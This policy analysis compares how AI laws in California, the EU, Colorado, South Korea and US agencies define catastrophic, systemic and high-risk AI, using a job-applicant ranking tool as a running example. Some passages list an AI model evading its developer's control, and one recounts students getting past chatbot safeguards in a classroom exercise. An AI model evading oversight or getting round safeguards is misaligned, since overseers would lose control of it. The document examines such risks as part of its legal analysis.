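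Removing the exemption meant that a developer would have had to keep following the bill's rules even if tests showed that its model was harmless. The LessWrong post had predicted that the first models above the threshold would have no hazardous capabilities, so the exemption would have freed most of them from the bill's duties. A note added to the post after the amendment says the change unfortunately made the bill more costly without improving safety. That is slightly overstated, because a required assessment could find a danger that a developer had wrongly ruled out.

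The list of harms also changed. Under the April version, a cyberattack that killed thousands of people but did just $100 million of damage counted only if it was "comparable" to the other harms. The June amendments added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct categories. In the final text, the California Legislature limited the cyberattack category to attacks that a model carried out or gave "precise instructions" for. The bill never specified how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

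"Critical harm" refers to harm itself, but the final bill would have imposed duties before any harm occurred. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed such a risk. They would have faced civil penalties only if a violation led to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill. A court could have intervened earlier, for example by ordering a developer to fix a serious weakness before continuing to sell access to the model.

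### "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53

SB 53 went through a similar change. In July 2025 the bill still had a separate definition of "dangerous capability", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows. The term covered a model's ability to give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, or evade the control of its developer or user. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale harm involving one of those capabilities.

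By September, legislators had made the capabilities part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from that month, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes this as one of several amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. In the enacted text, published by AGORA, a risk must meet four conditions to count as catastrophic.

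The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the act sets no minimum probability, so a developer has to judge whether, say, a one in a thousand chance of a deadly attack is material.

To meet the size condition, a model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The July version set the first threshold at more than 100 people. A fall in share prices doesn't count, so a model that cut a company's market value by $50 billion by spreading a rumour would not meet the condition through that loss alone.

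The harm must come from a **single incident**, so smaller harms from separate incidents are not added together. If criminals used a model for 10,000 unconnected frauds of $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The July text also counted harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", which could have covered one gang that committed many frauds.

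**The model's conduct.** In the incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition excludes cyberattacks in which a human supervises the model, which both earlier texts could cover. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid that causes $2 billion of damage. The July version of SB 53 would have covered this because the model assisted in a cyberattack. SB 1047's final text would have covered it if the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions. The enacted SB 53 doesn't, because a human supervised the model throughout.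 This is a large gap because the definition is meant to cover AI-enabled hacking, which the act's findings list among the catastrophic risks.

The act also excludes some risks that meet all the conditions. These are risks from lawful activity by the federal government, from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and from using the model with other software where the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

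SB 53 no longer requires a general comparison with a world without the model. Legislators made that comparison themselves when they chose the three kinds of conduct. A working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had advised them to focus on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond that from search engines and other existing technology. According to the September analysis, each kind of conduct would once have required expert knowledge. The fixed list spares developers a difficult argument, but it could become outdated as other tools improve.

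SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators defined the risk, but each developer decides what level of capability creates it. In the early version of SB 1047, legislators defined the dangerous capabilities themselves and developers tested for them.

### "Systemic risk" in the EU

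Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

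This definition is much broader than California's. It sets no minimum for deaths or damage and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so the 10,000 frauds could count together. It also includes harms that involve no injury or property damage, such as violations of fundamental rights. Because it is so broad, a provider can't tell from the definition alone which risks to test for.

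The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes "systemic risk" more concrete. Signatories that provide systemic-risk models must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. They must also look for other systemic risks. The first three risks resemble the conduct listed in SB 53, except that SB 53 excludes cyberattacks that a human supervises and the Code does not. SB 53 has no counterpart to harmful manipulation.

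The words "specific to" could become a problem. Suppose only the most advanced models can give a certain kind of help with weapons today, but ordinary models can do so in three years. On a literal reading, the risk would then no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though more people could cause the harm. A regulator could reply that advanced models still make the harm more likely or worse.

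"Systemic risk" also has a different meaning outside the AI Act. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, separates systemic risks from malicious use and malfunctions. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the report uses the term for effects of widespread reliance on AI, such as job losses, market concentration and many services failing at once because they use the same model. Help with a biological weapon is therefore a systemic risk in EU law but a malicious-use risk in the report.

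### Three difficult cases

A model might refuse to explain how to make a dangerous virus, but give expert-level help once outside experts remove the refusal with a little fine-tuning. Under the April 2024 version of SB 1047, that model had a hazardous capability if its help made mass casualties significantly easier to cause. The executive order would also have counted the ability, regardless of any safeguards.

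Safeguards matter more when the term describes risk. The final text of SB 1047 would have required developers to take safeguards into account in testing "as appropriate", but also to assess what later modifications could do. Good safeguards might have made the risk reasonable if users could reach the model only through the developer's website, but they would have made little difference if anyone could download the model and remove them. Similarly, under SB 53, a model might cross the developer's capability threshold without posing a material risk. In the EU, safeguards can reduce the risk but don't take a model out of the systemic-risk tier.

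Safeguards fail, which is one argument for looking at abilities as well. The committee's September analysis describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got around several chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. This is good evidence that those safeguards were weak but poorer evidence of a hazardous capability, because identifying a pathogen is much easier than making one, and the analysis mentions no comparison with students who used only a search engine.

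Suppose a model collects details from dozens of obscure virology papers and turns them into clear instructions for making a weapon. Every fact is public, but few people could have combined them. The April 2024 definition handled this case well because the model had a hazardous capability if the attack would have been significantly harder without it. The June replacement excluded harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", and a developer could have argued that this exclusion applied because the papers were public.

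The August amendments corrected this by requiring the information to be reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, uses almost the same example and concludes that an attack based on an expert synthesis of obscure papers would be a critical harm. SB 53 reaches a similar result because it excludes information only if it is available "in a substantially similar form", and a collection of papers is not similar in form to a set of instructions.

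The wording also determines whether another AI model can count as a public source. SB 1047's final text excluded only covered models and their derivatives, so a smaller model that gave the same instructions would have counted. SB 53 excludes every foundation model. It doesn't resolve what happens when someone posts instructions generated by a model on an ordinary website, a problem the committee had noticed in June 2024.

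**Manipulating voters.** Suppose a political group uses a model to run a million fake accounts, each of which befriends a few voters and changes their minds before an election. This is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because nobody dies and no property is damaged. Under SB 1047, a prosecutor could have called it another grave harm to public safety and security, but only by showing that it was comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. It fits the EU's definition of systemic risk, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it.

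California's legislators knew about the risk of election interference, since the September analysis begins its account of malicious uses with propaganda and attempts to influence elections. Leaving it out of the definition therefore looks like a policy decision, and giving California and the EU the same term would not remove the difference. One way to include it, given in the LessWrong post, is to say that a model has a hazardous capability if it makes swinging an American election much cheaper, for example by cutting the cost per vote to a fifth. But nobody has a reliable figure for what it now costs to change a vote, so a developer would struggle to test for this.

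### Can developers apply an ability test in time?

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that developers can't know what a model will do before training it. At the June hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company told the committee that lawmakers could not require model builders "to predict or prevent future harms". The bill's sponsors accepted part of this argument. According to Calvin, the bill originally required developers to specify their tests before training, and the August amendments moved that duty to just before release because testing is an iterative process.

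Supporters replied that if another company had already shown that a stronger model was harmless, the developer of a weaker one could often rely on that result. *thoughts on sb 1047* estimates that perhaps three organisations at a time would have had to make the full argument from scratch. This is a good answer for most developers, but it doesn't help with a model that is more capable than any before it, which is where an unexpected ability is most likely. The comparison also required the new model to score lower on all relevant benchmarks, and the post warns that reading "all" literally could give erratic results because scores are noisy.

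Tests after training also have limits, because a model that has an ability may still fail a test if the testers prompt it badly. At the hearing, Wiener pointed out that the large developers had publicly promised to run safety evaluations. Those promises suggest that the developers considered such tests feasible, but don't show that the tests were reliable enough to be the basis for ending a law's duties.

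Nevertheless, ability tests measure the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. They can exempt a large model that exceeds the threshold but was trained only to forecast the weather and can't help with any of the listed harms. The early version of SB 1047 used compute to decide which developers had to take precautions before training, and tests to decide which of them could stop taking those precautions. The objection that nobody can test an untrained model therefore applied to only part of the procedure, and legislators could have removed that part while keeping the exemption for models that passed their tests.

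They could also have set a different level of danger. The LessWrong post argues that SB 1047's bar is too low. One of the tests it suggests is whether a small team could use the model to kill more than a million people in one incident. A higher bar would exempt more models from the rules, but it would leave less time between the first model that met it and a disaster. The choice depends on how quickly models' abilities grow.

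SB 53 avoids the problem of predicting abilities by leaving the thresholds to developers, who can revise them as tests improve. But two companies could set different thresholds for help with biological weapons and both comply. A regulator, in California or elsewhere, learns little from a statement that a model is "below the threshold" without knowing what the threshold is and how the model was tested against it.

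## Definitions by use: "high-risk", "high-impact" and "consequential decision"

A definition by use depends on the job a finished AI system does, whatever the size or abilities of the model inside it. In the EU, a simple program that scores loan applicants can be "high-risk", while a system its provider intends only for writing poems is not, even if it is built on one of the world's most powerful models. Legislators who choose this kind of definition mostly worry about biased or inaccurate software that deprives people of a job, a loan or medical treatment.

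In a typical case, a company sells a hiring tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and gives the recruiter a ranked list, which the recruiter is free to ignore. Most of the laws below cover this tool, but for different reasons and with different consequences.

### Two routes to "high-risk" in the EU

Providers may sell "high-risk" AI systems in the EU if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk, one for regulated products and one for listed uses.

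Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the product route. The AI system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

In July 2026 the EU changed the definition of a safety component through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, the old definition was too unclear and risked making the high-risk category too wide. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for things like convenience, efficiency or quality control, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component unless its failure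 would endanger health and safety.

In a lift, for example, software that detects a person in the doorway and stops the door has a safety function. Software that sends the nearest lift to each caller only saves time, so it falls outside the definition unless a fault could hurt someone. The provider still has to work out what happens when the software fails, so the amendment probably saves less effort than the recitals suggest.

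Classifying an AI system as high-risk does not always subject it to the AI Act's own duties. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. Legislators are supposed to put matching requirements into each industry's own laws instead. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. An AI safety component in a factory robot can therefore still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of its maker's duties will come from the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must supplement that regulation with AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

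The "high-risk" label does not guarantee that an outsider has checked the product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official technical standards. The Omnibus preserves that choice for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also follows standards that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Few of these standards exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026.

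The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), covers only specific uses within the eight areas in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. For employment, the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which describes the ranking tool.

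The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026 but did not publish a draft until 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of uses as exhaustive, so a use that nobody anticipated is not covered until the Commission amends the annex. Classification depends on the purpose that the provider gives the system, and the provider must classify the system before selling it.

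A system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that scores companies is not. According to the draft, a company-scoring system is still not high-risk when it also checks the finances of an owner who is backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner could lose a house over that loan, so the distinction reflects the wording of the annex more than the risk to the person.

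The draft is stricter about two ways a provider might try to avoid the category. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules. If the parts together influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system, including when they are AI agents working together.

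### The exception for minor tasks

Some systems have a listed use but hardly affect anyone. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. Most of the examples below come from *Employment*, a European Commission web page of draft examples, but the letter-polishing tool is hypothetical.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example from hiring |
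|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews, or checking a lawyer's bar membership in an official register |
| (b) Improving the result of completed human work | Polishing a rejection letter that a recruiter has already written |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias |
| (d) A preparatory task | Organising the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search |

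The boundaries between these conditions are not always clear. The Commission's page describes the CV database as a "narrow procedural" task but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The mix-up does not change the result, but a provider has to record which condition it relies on.

A system that has a listed use and profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exception. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. The seller of the ranking tool could otherwise argue that a ranked list is only a preparatory task before the recruiter's decision, but that argument almost certainly fails because the tool scores individuals using their personal data. The Commission gives the same reason for denying the exception to a tool that runs background checks and labels applicants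 as low, medium or high risk.

The Commission would also treat the ranking tool as high-risk because of its influence. One of the Commission's examples is a nearly identical product whose rankings are a "primary input" even though recruiters can override them. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker could use almost the same software, but it is outside the listed use because the jobseeker controls it and the employer never sees the results. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect, which looks right for hiring tools that compare candidates.

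Providers decide for themselves whether their system is exempt from high-risk status. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), they must write down why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for exemption applies and why the system does no profiling. They must also register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the written assessment.

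The Omnibus removed two items from the registration form: a brief summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exception and a list of the countries where the system is available. Outsiders can still see that a provider has claimed the exception and which condition it relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. This saves providers little work, because they still have to write the full assessment, and it makes bad claims harder for journalists, rival companies and rejected applicants to spot.

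### When the EU's high-risk rules begin

The Omnibus postponed the main duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The European Parliament's timeline, updated in October, gives the same new dates. The official reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies they needed.

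The delay also affects systems released in the meantime, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling copies of it. The seller of the ranking tool could therefore release it in November 2027 and sell the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Most software changes often, though, so the exemption may not last long for a product like this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

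### Colorado's "high-risk" law, and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, also regulated "high-risk" AI systems but defined the term differently. A system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or terms for, things such as employment, education, loans, housing, insurance or health care.

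A "substantial factor" was any AI output that assisted in making the decision and could change the outcome. This test was easy to meet. For example, if an AI system ranked 300 job applications and a recruiter read only the top 30, the ranking could change who got the job. Colorado also excluded narrow procedural tasks and the detection of patterns in past decisions, much as the EU does.

The main difference between the two tests is that the EU classifies a system by the purpose its provider gives it, while Colorado classified it by what it did once someone deployed it. Suppose a recruiter pastes 300 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. The Colorado definition could have covered that use. In the EU, the chatbot was not high-risk when its provider sold it, but an employer that gives it a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's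 duties.

The Colorado law never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. Critics objected mainly to the law's broad scope, the burden on businesses that use AI, and uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan legislative committee recommended changes.

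The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 9 May 2026, as Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* reports, and Governor Jared Polis signed it five days later. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new bill, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Colorado's replacement AI law still uses "consequential decision" to define its scope, but no longer uses "high-risk" to do so. It covers "automated decision making technology" that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the firm noted in May that a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

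Colorado's 2024 law defined "high-risk" systems by their role in consequential decisions, so a company's spam filter or spreadsheet was outside the category unless it helped to decide something like who got a job. Readers who took "high-risk" in its everyday sense could easily miss this limit, and some descriptions of the change make the old law sound much wider than it was. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the 2024 law, which "regulated all 'high risk'" systems, with a new one that applies only to technology used for consequential decisions. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) similarly suggests that the old approach treated every business tool connected with AI as high-risk.

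The scope has narrowed somewhat. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the new law focuses on tools that process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions and recommendations, and "materially influence" appears to require more than the ability to alter an outcome. Still, Morrison Foerster (2026) finds that the law "retains broad applicability" to AI in consequential decisions.

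The larger change is to the duties. The 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. The new law drops both requirements and concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights. Colorado could have made these policy changes while keeping the term "high-risk", but dropping it makes people less likely to assume that a Colorado classification means the same as an EU one.

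### "High-impact" AI in South Korea and in US agencies

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines "high-impact AI" as systems that are used in a listed area and can significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport and the assessment of school pupils. They also include evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and duties; the act's examples are hiring and loan screening.

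The result is close to the EU's listed uses, but the procedure differs. A Korean business must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. A company with a borderline product can get an official answer early, whereas an EU provider must rely on its own assessment and may learn years later that a regulator disagrees. The Korean duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. An employer that buys the ranking tool for its own hiring is probably a "user" under the act, without those duties.

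US federal agencies use "high-impact" in a different sense, defined in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo governs the agencies' own use of AI and imposes no duties on private employers. AI is high-impact under the memo when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. The memo replaced Biden administration guidance that had used two terms, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.

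Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, uses "high-risk" roughly as the EU does. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 lists high-risk uses, including screening and evaluating job candidates, and would let a regulator add to the list.

### The job-applicant tool under each law

| Law or policy | Does it cover the ranking tool? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 | The provider intends it for evaluating candidates, and it profiles them |
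| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | Yes | The ranking assists the recruiter and could alter the outcome |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Very likely, from 1 January 2027 | The ranking materially influences a decision about employment |
| South Korea | Probably | Hiring is a named example, but the effect must be significant |
| US agency memo | Only if a federal agency uses it | The ranking must be a principal basis for the decision |
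| Brazil's bill, Senate text | Yes | Evaluating candidates is a listed use |
| California SB 53 | No | The act has no category for uses |

The answers would differ more if the recruiter relied on the tool less, for example by reading every application in full, interviewing 20 people and using the ranking only to break ties. The EU classification would stay the same, because the tool's purpose would not have changed. Colorado's 2024 law would still have covered the tool, since a tie-breaker can alter the outcome. Under the 2026 law, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the ranking's influence was material. In a federal agency, the ranking would probably not be a principal basis for the decision, so the memo would not cover the tool.

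An employer in Colorado could take advantage of this by requiring recruiters to treat the ranking as advisory. The policy's effect would depend on whether recruiters followed it when they had 300 applications to review and little time. The EU test avoids this problem, but it also covers tools that recruiters really do ignore.

SB 53 doesn't cover the tool under any of these assumptions. If the tool runs on a small model, nobody involved has duties under the act. If it runs on a frontier model, the model's developer has duties, but they would be the same if nobody used the model for hiring. Even if the tool wrongly rejected 100,000 qualified people because of their age, this would not be a catastrophic risk, because it would kill nobody and damage no property. California regulates automated hiring through other rules instead, including civil-rights regulations that took effect in October 2025.

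### Newsom's veto message

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he criticised it for lacking a definition by use. He wrote in his veto message that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

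A legislator who accepted the objection about settings would write something like the EU's list of uses or Colorado's test for consequential decisions. A legislator who accepted the objection about small models would want a test of dangerous abilities that applied to models of any size. Neither the EU's list nor Colorado's test would cover a small model that was unusually good at designing viruses, unless someone used it for a listed purpose or a consequential decision.

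The example of the job-applicant tool supports part of Newsom's objection. SB 1047 would have done nothing for applicants rejected by a biased tool, and harms of that kind are already happening to ordinary people. But the bill was meant to prevent mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million, so leaving hiring to other laws was not a defect.

The complaint about basic functions is even weaker. The bill's duties applied to the whole model, and a model that drafts emails for one customer may be able to help another attack a power grid. A developer can't secure the dangerous abilities against theft and leave the harmless ones unprotected, because both are stored in the same model weights.

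A stronger reply from supporters of early regulation is that some dangers arise before anyone has put a model to a particular use. A thief can copy a model before its developer has sold it to anyone. A developer might lose control of a model during testing, when there is no deployer and no intended purpose to classify. No provider will list making nerve agents as an intended purpose, so a definition based on declared purposes will miss the most serious misuse.

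European legislators similarly decided that a list of high-risk uses was not enough, even though the EU's list was the most detailed anywhere. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by level of risk, and the Parliament and the Council later added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

This reply establishes that some duties have to begin before deployment, but not that training compute is the right trigger for them. Newsom's point about small models remains a fair criticism of that choice, though he doesn't seem to have considered it decisive. A year later he signed SB 53, which also begins with a compute threshold and applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model, although its duties are lighter.

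Definitions by use have also been slow to produce working rules. In early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, while the EU's main duties for high-risk systems were still a year away and Colorado had repealed its version before it took effect. The definitions are only part of the reason, since late standards, industry opposition and a lawsuit also contributed. But a law about uses has to work for hospitals, banks, schools and every employer that buys a ranking tool, whereas SB 53 applies to perhaps a few dozen developers. A governor who wanted California to regulate high-risk settings instead of large models would therefore have been choosing the slower approach.

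## "General-purpose AI": a term for breadth, and the line between model and system

A list of high-risk uses works well for products with one purpose but poorly for a chatbot, which can both draft contracts and rank job applicants. European legislators therefore added a category to the AI Act based on how many different things a model can do.

### How the term entered the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose. By 2022 researchers and lobbyists were arguing about systems without a fixed purpose but had no agreed name for them. The Future Society, a nonprofit, reviewed 28 definitions in 2023 and found that they mixed up foundation models, generative AI and general-purpose systems (recounted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

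OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the question urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act that defined both "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system" (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The final text does not include "foundation model" or "generative AI" as a separate category. Negotiators reached that compromise on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

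The EU institutions disagreed mainly about duties. According to Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, the Parliament wanted public disclosures for every foundation model, the Council preferred a voluntary code of conduct because it feared for young European companies, and the Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models. The Commission's tiered approach prevailed. Replacing "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" mattered less, since the two definitions were similar.

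The EU AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, Chapter V, alongside its rules for high-risk systems. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from an association of privacy professionals, explains that legislators could not put all general-purpose AI in one of the existing risk classes because the risk depends on the context in which someone uses the model.

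### Foundation, generative and frontier models

| Term | What puts a model in the category |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | Training on broad data, and adaptability to many tasks |
| General-purpose AI model | The range of tasks it can perform competently |
| Generative AI | The production of content, such as text or images |
| Frontier AI | Ability near or beyond that of the best existing models |

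People often use these terms interchangeably because a leading language model fits all four, but other models fit only some of them. A program that only composes music is generative but too narrow to be general-purpose, and a modest language model can be general-purpose but far from the frontier.

"Frontier" also has more than one meaning. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used it for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper avoided "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse its category with the EU's, and it acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a law. California's SB 53 made the term precise by using compute, but removed possible danger from the definition.

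A definition by breadth misses dangerous specialised models. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for highly toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems out of their category because they thought more targeted laws would suit them better. The EU's systemic-risk tier contains only general-purpose models, so a narrow model like this one cannot enter it, however dangerous it is.

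### What the definition requires

Under point 63 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. Self-supervision appears in the definition only as an example, so a model trained in another way can qualify. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of the data from the rest, without human labels.

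The definition applies however the provider distributes the model, whether as a download, through a chatbot or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Models used only for research, development or prototyping stay outside the definition until the provider puts them on the market.

None of this establishes how many tasks make a "wide range", or how well a model must perform them. Adams points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't explain "competently". He also questions competence as a criterion, since incompetence in people is often a reason to regulate them. A model that gives bad medical, legal and financial advice might do more harm than one that gives good advice, but the definition more clearly covers the second.

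Point 66 defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a general-purpose model that can itself serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. A chatbot usually meets this definition, but a tool that only ranks job applications doesn't, even if it contains the same model. Chapter V applies to general-purpose models, not systems, so a company that merely builds a chatbot on someone else's model has no duties under it.

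### The 10^23 criterion

Under the indicative criterion in the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission used this criterion because it decided that it could not list every ability that would make a model general. It singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

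The figure comes from a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, which describes models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. According to the Commission, training such a model typically takes about 10^23 operations. By the formula *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, that corresponds to roughly 17 trillion tokens for a billion parameters. A billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need only 1.2×10^22 operations and would fall below the criterion, although 2 trillion tokens is still a large amount of data and the recital arguably describes the model.

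The consultation draft would have included it because the threshold was then 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that its examples of smaller models were unrepresentative, since universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. Even at 10^23, the criterion covers many more models than the 10^25 presumption of systemic risk. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

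A model can meet the criterion and still not be general-purpose. Most of the Commission's examples concern narrow models trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold:

- A model that transcribes speech meets both parts of the criterion, because it generates text. If it can competently do little else, it is not a general-purpose model.
- A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather fails the second part, because it generates neither language nor images from text. Its narrowness confirms the result.
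- A model that makes sound effects can also produce speech, but its speech stops making sense within a short conversation. The Commission leaves it out if sound effects are all it does well.

Conversely, a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

The Commission's examples are not entirely consistent. It treats text-to-image models as potentially general because they can create many kinds of picture, but it treats a model that writes songs from lyrics and instructions as narrow, even though songs also vary a great deal. The difference may have more to do with which industries the Commission thinks need regulating than with generality.

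Testing for breadth directly would be closer to the legal definition than estimating compute. Burden and colleagues (2025) propose assessing four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; forming and learning concepts; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Such tests would cost more, especially for small companies, and regulators would still have to choose a pass mark. The Commission says it may use benchmarks later.

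### One model in a recruitment product

The ranking tool from the previous section shows how the categories divide responsibility. A model company sells access to a general-purpose language model through an API in the EU. A software company builds the tool on that model and sells it to employers under its own name.

The model company is the provider of the model, and the software company is the provider of a high-risk AI system. An employer that uses the tool is its deployer.

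| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation of the model for regulators | Model company |
| Give documentation to companies that build systems on the model | Model company |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Model company |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Model company, but only if the model is in the systemic-risk tier |
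| Meet the requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy for the tool | Software company |

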